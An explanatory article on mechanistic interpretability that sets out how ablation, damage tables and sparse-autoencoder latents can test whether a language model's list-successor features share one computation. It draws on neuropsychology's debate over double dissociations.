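# Ablation tests of whether many features in a language model share one generating mechanism

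## What does it mean for many features to come from one mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. By designing the training procedure, developers specify how the model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study the internals of trained networks to find out how they work.

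Researchers find groups of internal signals in language models that look like instances of one pattern. A model may have a signal for the next weekday, another for the next month and another for the next number. A single computation may produce all three, or the model may have learned each one separately because each helped it predict some kind of text. Experimenters can test this by ablation, which means removing a part of the trained model and measuring what fails. Removing a shared computation should impair all the signals in the group, while removing a computation used for only one signal should impair only that signal. Using this test requires some knowledge of the model's parts, which are easiest to learn by following one prediction through a model.

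### One forward pass

Suppose the input is "Monday, Tuesday," and the model predicts "Wednesday". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which make this prediction in a forward pass, a single run from the input to the scores for the next token.

The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through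 it.

The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, and a head moves information from one position to another. For position *i* it computes a weight A_ij for each position *j* up to that point, and adds

Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

to the stream, where x_j is the head's input from the stream at position *j* and W_OV is a matrix that determines which information the head copies and in what form. In the example the prediction happens at the last comma. The stream there starts out with little more than the information that the token is a comma, so some head has to put weight on "Tuesday" and bring its contents across.

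The *MLP block* processes each position separately and consists of *neurons*, often thousands. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the current state of the stream, then adds a fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to that number. A neuron that responds to "Tuesday" and whose output vector makes "Wednesday" more likely would be the simplest form of stored association.

After the last block a final matrix, W_U, turns the stream at the last position into one raw score per token, the *logit*, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Apart from some rescaling along the way, the scores come from a plain sum:

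logits = W_U (token vector + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP blocks)

This sum makes *ablation* easy to define. An experimenter replaces one term, such as the output of one head, with a value meant to carry no relevant information: zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text. The experimenter then runs the rest of the model and measures how far the logit of "Wednesday" has fallen relative to that of a wrong answer such as "Friday". An MLP block, a single neuron, a direction in the stream or a piece of the weights can be ablated in the same way, and the word *component* covers all of these, including heads. Ablating a component also changes what later blocks compute, because they take their input from the stream.

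*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a language model to a jury that deliberates in relays. Each layer is a fresh panel of jurors, which receives only the notes that earlier panels left on a communal table, the residual stream. No juror sees the whole case, and if a few had been absent, others would have done their share of the work. This redundancy complicates ablation, because other components may compensate for the ones removed.

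### Features, and how researchers find them

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active across languages, paraphrases and images. When they pushed the model's activations along that direction, its responses kept returning to the bridge. When a model predicts the next item in a list of weekdays ending in Tuesday, we would expect features such as "the last item was Tuesday" and, by the end of its computation, "the next weekday is Wednesday".

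It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. Mostly it does not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, and gives each feature its own combination of neurons. To pull the combinations apart, they trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rewrite each activation vector **x** as

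**x** ≈ **b** + Σ_i f_i(**x**) **d**_i

Here **b** is a constant, each **d**_i is a direction, or *latent*, and f_i(**x**) is how strongly that latent is active. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so that only a few latents are active at once. They extracted 4,096 latents from an MLP with 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely, and 131,072 in the largest.

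Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The distinction matters for families of similar latents because they depend on both the model and how the autoencoder divided up its activations. Their resemblance therefore cannot establish how the model produces them.

### The next item in a list

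The model continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday", "March, April" with "May", and "7, 8" with "9". The three features "the next weekday", "the next month" and "the next number" make up a *feature family*. There are two simple ways to build a model that behaves like this.

In one of them, the model converts the last item into its place in a list and a label for that list, so "Tuesday" becomes "second, weekday" and "April" becomes "fourth, month". A single step adds one to the place, and the model then turns the new place and the label back into a word. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports attention heads that seem to do the addition in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) identifies such a head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

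The other way is for the model to store each successor separately, without representing its place in the list. It stores that "Wednesday" follows "Tuesday" and that "May" follows "April", and handles numbers by some other means. It can store these pairs easily because there are only seven weekdays and twelve months, and they often appear in order in the training text. The two designs give the same answers on familiar lists, so we can't tell from outputs alone which one a model uses.

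The *shared-mechanism hypothesis* is that one computation produces all members of the family. The *separate-mechanisms hypothesis* is that each member has its own computation, which the model learned because that member was useful.

A mechanism can count as one computation even if it consists of dozens of neurons, each doing a fraction of the job, as long as the same neurons do the same job for weekdays, months and numbers. A common location is not enough. A single attention head could map "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" and "April" to "May" through two unrelated entries in the same matrix. Removing the head would eliminate both abilities, even though they never shared an operation. Whether a mechanism is shared also depends on which family of features is being considered. A stored list of weekdays is shared by the seven transitions within the week, but it is separate from the lists for months and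 numbers.

Each list needs some private processing, since "Tuesday" and "April", for example, are different tokens. This makes the *mixed case*, in which a common stage does part of the processing and private stages finish it, a serious candidate. If S is the common stage and R_k is the private stage for list *k*, the feature's activation on input *x* is R_k(S(*x*)). Under the separate-mechanisms hypothesis, the activation is instead an unrelated function M_k(*x*) for each list. The purely shared mechanism is the limit of the mixed case in which R_k does almost nothing.

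Something close to the mixed case turned up in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, with the machinery it also uses for plain sums, weekdays and hours, and later layers turn 14 into February. The two stages can fail separately. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the researchers copied the activity of the common stage into a plain addition problem, and in 63% of these interventions the correct sum came out. The addition had worked and the conversion back to a month had not. (They studied one model, and they leave open how it performs the conversion.)

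### Two senses of "generating"

A feature's *generating mechanism* is whatever computes it in the trained model each time the model processes a text. The term doesn't cover how the model acquired the feature during training, including which data it saw, in what order, and under what pressure to predict better.

Features can share a mechanism now without sharing an origin in training, and the reverse is also possible. A model might learn the weekdays early and the months somewhat later, then develop a general "add one" step that takes over both. The features would then share a mechanism despite their separate origins, and the old weekday associations may remain in the weights, unused. Alternatively, a large number of lists in the training text might push a model to learn many successions at about the same time, each in its own neurons. Those features would have a common cause in training but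 separate mechanisms.

An ablation compares two forward passes through the same trained model, one intact and one damaged. The comparison involves no training, so the result bears directly only on the first question. If removing the old weekday associations changes nothing, that is evidence that the intact model does not depend on them now, but it may have depended on them entirely earlier in training.

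Naomi Saphra argues for studying models through their training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she compares some structures in trained networks to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function, and warns that side effects of training are easy to mistake for crucial parts. Her allegory *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* classes interventions on a finished model as instance-level evidence, meaning evidence about what a fully trained model does on a given input. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without knowing a model's origins, one does not understand why anything in it works. That seems too strong for the question here. She is more moderate in the 2023 essay, where she grants that simple claims about a static model need no training history and that causal claims require interventions.

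The historical question has had less attention. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described which mechanisms networks learned, and has done less to explain how and why they form. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) gives a practical reason to explain their formation as well, which is that an explanation of a training process can apply to any model it produces, whereas an explanation of one finished model concerns one set of weights.

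### Why the difference matters

A general algorithm should extend to new cases. If a model has a real "add one" step, it can continue a list that it rarely or never saw in training, provided it can work out the items' positions. Stored associations don't help with a list that was never stored. Modular addition, in which sums start over at a limit like the hours on a clock, is a clear laboratory example. As Queloz and Beckmann retell it, a small network trained on a table of such sums seemed at first only to memorise them. After much longer training, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply, and a compact circuit had replaced the memorised examples.

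If further training or an attempt to edit the model damaged the "add one" step of a general algorithm, errors should also appear in weekdays, months and numbers together. A wrong entry in a store of months would affect only one month. Anyone who wants to repair or remove a single ability therefore needs to know whether it comes from a general algorithm or from stored entries.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that how far to trust a model depends on whether it relies on content-specific links or a general mechanism. In their example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku read a description of a pregnant patient and proposed asking about visual disturbances. The symptoms activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and this feature activated further symptoms of the disease. When experimenters suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model instead suggested asking about decreased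 appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The links are correct but specific to this content, so they justify trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. A general addition circuit justifies trust in sums that no one has checked, provided that the model actually uses the circuit on the new input and the circuit controls the answer.

Real models may well lie between the two extremes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each cover a range of inputs. For instance, one neuron promotes answers between 150 and 180 on subtraction problems whose result lies in that range. Such a rule covers far more than one memorised sum but far less than all of subtraction. Several rules contribute to each answer, so the model may still answer correctly if it loses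 one.

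## What should happen to the family if the mechanism is shared, and if it is not?

How large a loss is, and whether it falls on one feature or on the whole family, depends on how the experimenter measures it. Each feature needs a score. For "the next weekday" this could be the *logit difference*, the logit of the right day minus that of a wrong one, averaged over many prompts. The experimenter records the score in the intact model (the clean score), ablates component *m*, and records it again. The damage to feature *f* is then

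D(m, f) = (clean score − ablated score) / clean score

A damage of 0 means that the ablation did not change the score, and a damage of 1 means that it reduced the score to zero. If the score is a logit difference, the right and wrong answers then have equal logits, and damage rises above 1 when the wrong answer has the higher logit. Damage is negative if the ablation improves the score. The clean score must be well above zero, because dividing by a very small number makes a trivial change look like large damage.

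### The damage table

Computing D for each pair of component and feature gives a *damage table*, with components as rows and features as columns. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern in this table.

In the mixed case, R_k(S(*x*)), all the lists share the stage S, and each list has a private stage R_k. If the experimenter replaces the output of S with a fixed value, every private stage receives that value regardless of *x*, so the model gives the same answer after "Tuesday" as after "Friday". Over a balanced set of prompts, this answer is right no more often than the alternatives, so the average logit difference falls to about zero and D(S, *k*) is about 1 for every list. Ablating R_k damages only performance on list *k*. The table therefore has high entries all along the row for S, and the rows for the private stages have one high entry each, on a diagonal.

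If the private stages do almost nothing, the effects on the diagonal are close to zero and only the common row remains, which is the pattern for a purely shared mechanism. If the mechanisms are separate, there is no S to remove. Ablating one list's computation M_k cannot affect a feature that the model computes without it, so only the diagonal shows effects.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Three columns are for features in the list family. The bracket column is for a feature that represents the need to close an open bracket, which is unrelated to lists.

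| Ablated component | Next weekday | Next month | Next number | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

For the top left entry, suppose the clean score for the next weekday is 5.0 and falls to 1.0 without component A. The damage is then (5.0 − 1.0) / 5.0 = 0.80.

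Component A looks like a common stage, since its loss does heavy damage to all three list features and almost none to the bracket. B, C and D form the diagonal, so this imaginary model is a mixed case. E harms the list features nearly as much as A does, but it harms the bracket even more, and it probably does something that most predictions need. Without the bracket column nobody could tell A from E. (A serious test goes further and adds matched controls, which are comparable ablations that the hypothesis says should spare the family.)

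The entries in a column need not add up to 1, because D does not measure a component's share of the credit. The weekday column has 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B because the two work in series and the feature needs both. A row of zeros does not prove that a component is unused, since other components may compensate when it is ablated, which is called self-repair.

Real tables can also show patterns that fit neither hypothesis. A row might show high damage for weekdays and months but low damage for numbers, which would suggest that a smaller family shares a common stage than the experimenter had in mind. A bag of heuristics, like the one Nikankin and colleagues describe for arithmetic, should produce many rows of modest damage that partly overlap, with no common row and no clean diagonal.

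### Measuring at the feature or at the output

The experimenter can take the score from the feature's activation, such as the strength of an SAE latent for "the next weekday is Wednesday", or from the model's output. The activation measures a generating mechanism more directly, because the output also depends on everything the model computes after the feature.

Measuring both the latent's activation and the model's output helps to locate the failure. If both scores fall, the component probably contributes to producing the feature. If only the output falls, the component acts later, perhaps by turning the feature into a word, the step that failed in the month questions of Feucht and colleagues. If only the activation falls, the model may have another route to the answer, other components may have compensated, or the answer may never have depended on that latent.

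Activations can also mislead. Ablating a component in a later layer than the feature cannot change the feature's activation, so a zero in that cell is uninformative. Many SAE latents are also exactly zero below a threshold, so a moderate loss can zero out a weakly active latent while barely changing a strongly active one. Projecting the activation vector onto the latent's direction avoids the threshold, but the SAE learned that direction from the intact model, and it may fit the ablated model less well.

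### Equal losses that look selective

Thresholds cause more trouble at the output, where experimenters often count right answers. Suppose the intact model gives the right weekday a margin of 5 logits over the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the right month a margin of only 1. If ablating a shared component reduces both margins by 2, the weekday margin falls to 3 and the answer stays right, while the month margin falls to −1 and the answer becomes wrong. Measured by accuracy alone, the ablation appears to affect months but not weekdays, even though it reduced both margins equally.

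Probabilities also distort the comparison. If only the right answer and one competitor matter, a fall in margin from 5 to 3 lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.3% to 95.3%, a drop of 4 percentage points. The month's margin falls by the same amount, from 1 to −1, but its probability drops 46 points, from 73% to 27%.

The formula for D does not solve this by itself. A loss of two logits is 0.4 times the weekday score and 2.0 times the month score, so the shared loss looks selective in the damage table too. Whether weakening a common mechanism should cause equal losses in logits or in proportion depends on how the mechanism feeds into the answer. If the private stages multiply what they receive, weakening the common stage should reduce every score by the same fraction. If the common stage adds a fixed amount to what the model has stored for each list, every score should lose the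 same number of logits, and a well-memorised list will show less damage in proportion. The experimenter should therefore state in advance which pattern the hypothesis predicts, and report the raw losses alongside D.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, produced the effect in a small network with 100 hidden units (the neurons between input and output). The network learned some mappings that followed a rule and others that were arbitrary, and some items appeared twenty times as often as others in training. The regular and the frequent items ended up furthest from the threshold for a correct response, and they were the last to fail as he removed more connections at random. Removing hidden units or shrinking all the weights had much the same result. The network had no separate part for any type of item, yet its accuracy under damage made some types look robust and others fragile.

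He also explains in the same way Marchman's contrary finding, reported in 1993, that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones. Her network had seen the irregular items up to 15 times as often, and in Bullinaria's simulations a large enough difference in frequency reversed the usual advantage of regular items. The lists in a family surely differ in frequency too, since the days of the week appear in a model's training text far more often than the signs of the zodiac. Comparing lists with similar clean margins removes much of the problem.

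Partial removal is another way to check for it. The experimenter multiplies the suspected component's useful output by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 in small steps. If the mechanism is shared, the margins of all family members should fall over the same range, including those whose answers are still right. In the example above, the weekday margin would fall from 5 towards 3 while the month margin fell from 1 to −1. Accuracy would drop at different points for different members, in an order that the clean margins predict. If the mechanisms are separate, turning down the weekday component should leave the month margin unchanged.

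The scores need not fall in straight lines or at the same rate, because later layers can respond abruptly to a gradual change. Scores falling together is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because turning down a component that is important to all of the model's work would lower every score too.

### Structures that imitate a shared generator

Ablating a component can impair every feature in the family even if the component generates none of them. For example, the same attention head may carry "Tuesday", "April" and "8" to the final comma in their respective sequences. Without that head, all three predictions fail even if the model stores each successor separately, because the model needs the current item to look up the next one.

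It is hard to tell from a damage table alone whether the features share an "add one" step or only the delivery of their input. Both have the form R_k(S(*x*)), and the table shows only that each R_k depends on S, not what S computes. Adding a column for repeating the last item of a list can help. Repetition requires the delivery but no addition, so an ablation that also destroys repetition has probably removed the shared input. An ablation that leaves repetition intact and stops only the step to the next item is much better evidence of a common operation.

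Features can share an output stage instead of a generating mechanism. For example, a late MLP block might strengthen whichever next item the earlier layers have computed, whether day, month or number. Removing that block would lower all the logit differences but leave the features' activations intact. This is the main reason to measure both the activations and the logit differences.

An attention head could hold unrelated entries for weekdays and months in one matrix. Its row would be high for both features, and turning it down gradually would lower them together. Detecting this requires ablating smaller pieces, such as single directions in what the head reads or writes. If one piece removes the weekdays and spares the months, and another does the reverse, the pieces' rows form a diagonal, as expected if the entries are unrelated. If every piece that matters for weekdays also matters for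 months, the evidence for a shared operation is stronger. A common row is weaker evidence of sharing when the component is larger. An entire layer contains so many computations that removing it could harm almost any family.

### What neuropsychology learned about this inference

Psychologists have long argued about inferences of this kind. Cognitive neuropsychologists infer how the normal mind is organised from which abilities brain-injured patients lose and which they keep. Their best-known evidence is the *double dissociation*, in which one patient fails at task 1 but not task 2 and another shows the reverse. In a damage table, the two patients would be two rows of the diagonal.

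*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes an early case of two patients with opposite memory impairments. After surgery on both temporal lobes, H.M. could repeat a string of six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which memories reach the long-term store through the short-term one. After a head injury, K.F. could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. When a colleague suggested this, the psychologist Tim Shallice at first replied that it was theoretically impossible. Together, the two patients shifted opinion towards the view that there is a second route into long-term memory.

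Joint deficits have never been considered as strong evidence as dissociations. Davies explains that two separate systems may sit so close together in the brain that almost any injury to one also damages the other. In that case, losing both abilities reflects the brain's anatomy and is no evidence about whether the abilities share a process. This is a problem for the shared-mechanism hypothesis, because it predicts a joint deficit. Ablation has an advantage over a stroke, since the experimenter chooses the lesion and can make it as small as one direction. But superposition means that a single neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, so even a small lesion can damage separate mechanisms together.

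A dissociation in only one direction is open to a different objection. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run. Walking still uses the knee, but running demands more of it. Shallice called such cases *resource artefacts* in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, and the scale trap in ablation is similar. Shallice (1991), *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists several possible artefacts, including differences in the resources that tasks need, differences between patients before the injury, and reorganisation after it.

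Under a careless definition, a resource artefact can count as a double dissociation. Davies explains Shallice's argument for this. Suppose that one system performs both tasks, and that as damage increases, performance on task 1 holds up at first and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A mildly injured patient may then do better on task 1 than on task 2, and a severely injured patient may do better on task 2 than on task 1, even though they differ only in the amount of damage. Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task, requiring patient A to beat patient B on task 1 and B to beat A on task 2. If both tasks draw on a single resource and more of it never hurts, the patient with less of it cannot do better on either task.

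For a damage table, this means comparing entries within each column as well as along each row. Components B and C in the invented table pass because ablating B damages weekdays more than ablating C does (0.60 against 0.05), and ablating C damages months more than ablating B does (0.55 against 0.05).

Kadlec and van Rooij, writing in the same discussion as Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), favour a stricter criterion. They return to a framework that Dunn and Kirsner published in 1988, whose central pattern is the *reversed association*. In this pattern, two scores rise and fall together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. If a single process drives both scores, and more of it always helps, then plotting one score against the other should give a single rising curve. A reversed association cannot fit on that curve, so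 it implies at least two processes. Partial ablation of several components, at many levels of damage, produces the data for this plot.

#### Double dissociations in one system

Even a proper crossover can occur without a part dedicated to either task. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. Davies reports that removing 20% of the connections that carry the spelling forward severely impaired the reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the recurrent connections, which clean up a rough initial estimate of the meaning, impaired the reading of concrete words more. Every connection helped process both kinds of word. Concrete words had more semantic features in the network, so they relied more on the clean-up, while abstract words relied more on the forward path.

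Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly over the word "module". The two sites do different work and the two kinds of word rely on them to different degrees, so the dissociation reflects a real difference within the network. That seems right, and it suggests that a diagonal in a language model is evidence that features rely unequally on the ablated components, but does not show that the model has one component for months and another for weekdays.

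Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network and got both deficits from a single site. They trained ten networks to map spellings to meanings, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning mostly harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the recurrent connections produced only concrete-word deficits. Their criterion was lenient because it counted any network that did worse on one kind of word, so small random differences would be enough.

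Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, took the argument from chance further. They trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged versions of it, each missing a random 3% of its connections. Some versions kept most of their regular verbs and lost many irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. A few did better than the intact network, so their entries in a damage table would be negative. Juola and Plunkett conclude that double dissociations can be the tails of a bell curve. The irregular nouns are a weak example, because the intact network got only 20 of them right, so each word was worth five percentage points.

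Bullinaria found that apparent double dissociations in small networks disappeared as he added hidden units, leaving only the single dissociation in which regular items outlast irregular ones. In a small network, one unit can contribute so much to an answer that it acts as a module by itself. He estimates that avoiding this takes tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Language models are vastly larger than these networks, but they could still have this problem when only a few components contribute to a particular answer.

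A larger study by Plunkett and Bandelow in 2006 did find the pattern again, though rarely. According to Davies, they damaged 13,720 copies of one network, removing 1% of the connections from each, and counted an ability as intact at 95% of its normal level and impaired at 50% or below. By this standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. The chance that two copies picked at random form a double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million, but 13,720 copies make about 94 million pairs, so a search through all of them will find 126. A researcher who ablates thousands of components and presents the two most striking results has done this kind of search. Repeating the measurement on new prompts helps rule out noise, but not a freak effect of the particular lesion. Testing for that requires similar ablations of other components.

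Davies does not think that such results discredit the method. His reply is that neuropsychologists never had a rule that leads from a double dissociation to separate modules with certainty. They infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and the evidence can shift the balance between two theories without settling it. If T₁ is the theory of one mechanism, T₂ the theory of two, and DD the double dissociation, then

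Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The 1.3 in a million is an estimate of Pr(DD | T₁). Estimating Pr(DD | T₂), the probability under two mechanisms, would require the same series of random lesions in a network with two routes, one trained only on regular verbs and the other only on irregular ones. Researchers can't do this with patients, but they could build small models with a known shared or separate mechanism and record how often each produces a given damage table.

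The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, required the two patients to have injuries in different places. Later neuropsychologists dropped this condition, but Davies argues that it can strengthen the inference. Ablation meets the condition whenever two rows stand for components that do not overlap.

Errors also occur in the other direction. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically fail to reveal the modules a system has. Two abilities can also dissociate in both directions while sharing several processes, because each needs something that the other does not. Weekdays and months could therefore show a clean diagonal and still share an "add one" step that the experimenter has not yet ablated.

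## How are the feature family and the suspected mechanism chosen?

The experimenter chooses both the features (the columns of a damage table) and the components to ablate (the rows), and has to choose the features first. Suppose someone instead ablates a component, lists the twenty features that are damaged most, notices that many of them concern sequences, and calls these the family. Ablating the component will of course damage every member of this family, because the members were chosen by how much the ablation damaged them. A component with several unrelated functions might well pass the same test, because people can easily find a theme in twenty features.

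Researchers can avoid this problem by listing the family's members before any ablation, using a criterion that does not depend on ablation. The criterion might be a task ("continue a list that has a fixed order"), a published hierarchy of words, or similarity between latents. It also helps to list some near misses, such as repeating the last weekday, that should still work after the ablation if the hypothesis is true. The list then stays fixed, so if the ablation does not affect the months, they remain in the family and the hypothesis has failed for them.

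Many families come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because it supplies thousands of latents to group. But an SAE can produce a family that the model does not have, or hide one that it does.

### How an SAE creates and hides families

One feature of the model can take up several latents, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, where one latent was active on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A classifier for "starts with L" did much better with both latents than with only one, which suggests that they are two parts of one feature. A researcher who counted them as two members of a family would probably find that they fail together under ablation, but would learn very little about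 whether different features share a mechanism.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, a latent for "starts with S" was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A different latent, specific to the word "short", carried the missing information. Training penalises an SAE for active latents, and "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can add the S direction to the "short" latent and activate one latent instead of two without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature was inactive whenever the more specific feature was active.

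The "short" latent pointed about a fifth as much in the S direction as the main S latent did. But it was about five times as active on the token "short", so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect.

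In a damage table, this would look like a private mechanism for the first letter of "short". But the model may well compute first letters the same way for every word, with only the SAE treating "short" separately. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not remove it. Linear classifiers trained directly on the activations identified first letters better than any latent did, so it seems wise to measure each family member with such a classifier as well as with a latent.

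Which features belong to a family can also depend on chance, because an SAE starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs so that the directions agreed as closely as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at least 0.7 for both the directions the latents read and the directions they write. For Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, 42% were shared, and with nine seeds about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all as noise.

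Even two latents that point the same way may be active on different inputs, in which case removing them does different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders (networks that turn images into vectors). Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match in an SAE from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′, over the same images:

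error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Of 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions failed. Splitting seems to explain few of the failures, because a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE passed only slightly more often than the single match (1,852 pairs against 1,790 in the best setting).

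These percentages come from images and may be quite different for language models, but the same procedure can be used. An experimenter can identify the family in SAEs trained with different seeds and keep the features whose ablation has the same effect in every SAE, as long as this is done before ablating the suspected mechanism.

A feature family may also appear without any training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting models. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge which tokens should activate it. In many settings the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. The latents of the random models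 mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A set of latents for "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on could arise this way, since those words recur in the text. If the same set appears in a randomised copy of the model, it is not evidence of a learned computation.

### Families from co-occurrence and from a dictionary of words

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a "feature family" within one SAE in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts, each embedding being a single vector that summarises a text. For each pair of latents *i* and *j*, they calculated the fraction of abstracts activating *i* that also activated *j*. They discarded fractions below 0.1, kept the strongest links that connected the latents without forming a loop, and pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. The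 result is a tree with a general "parent" at the top and specific "children" below. Children often occur with their parent but seldom with one another. A typical family had five to seven members.

This method chooses the family before the ablation, as required, but it would not find the list family. The features for "the next weekday" and "the next month" are almost never active in the same place, because one is active at the comma after "Tuesday" and the other at the comma after "April". Co-occurrence also groups features by subject, and features on the same subject need not come from the same computation. For example, latents for galaxies and telescopes may occur together only because astronomers write about both.

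Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, instead took their families from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with apple, banana and pear under fruit. The grouping therefore owes nothing to the SAE. They began with a theory of absorption. Suppose *k* children are active, each consisting of a shared direction plus a private part of squared length α², and every active latent costs λ. Giving each child its own latent costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Using one latent for the shared direction costs λ, plus an error of α²*k* for the private parts it leaves out. The shared latent is cheaper when

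λ ≥ α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

Families with a low threshold should therefore be the ones in which an SAE favours the shared direction. Zhang and colleagues measured this preference in SAEs for Pythia-160M as a gap, defined as how well the latents match the family's shared direction minus how well they match the children's own directions on average. They chose the exact measure using 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new families. Under the theory, the rank correlation between threshold and gap should be negative. It was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11 on the first set, and −0.61 and −0.91 on the new families.

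They then replaced the children in each family with children from other families, keeping the family size where possible, and repeated the analysis 500 times. None of the scrambled versions gave a correlation as strong (p = 0.002, the smallest value that 500 draws allow). This control is useful for anyone who proposes a family, because it checks whether the method also finds structure in unrelated features, such as apple, Tuesday and violin.

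The measure calls for some caution because the team adopted it after the one they had registered in advance failed. The registered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, when they had required −0.6 or lower, and they traced much of that correlation to family size. The later measure passed a fair test on new families, but in one small model. Adding the shared direction to the residual stream also raised the parent category's score by exactly as much as adding a child's direction did. The experiments therefore support a common subspace for each family, but leave open whether a single computation writes to it.

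### One feature or seven?

Some families have only one member. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in order. Each point takes two coordinates to describe. They count such a feature as truly two-dimensional if no rotation of the axes splits it into two features that are independent or never active together.

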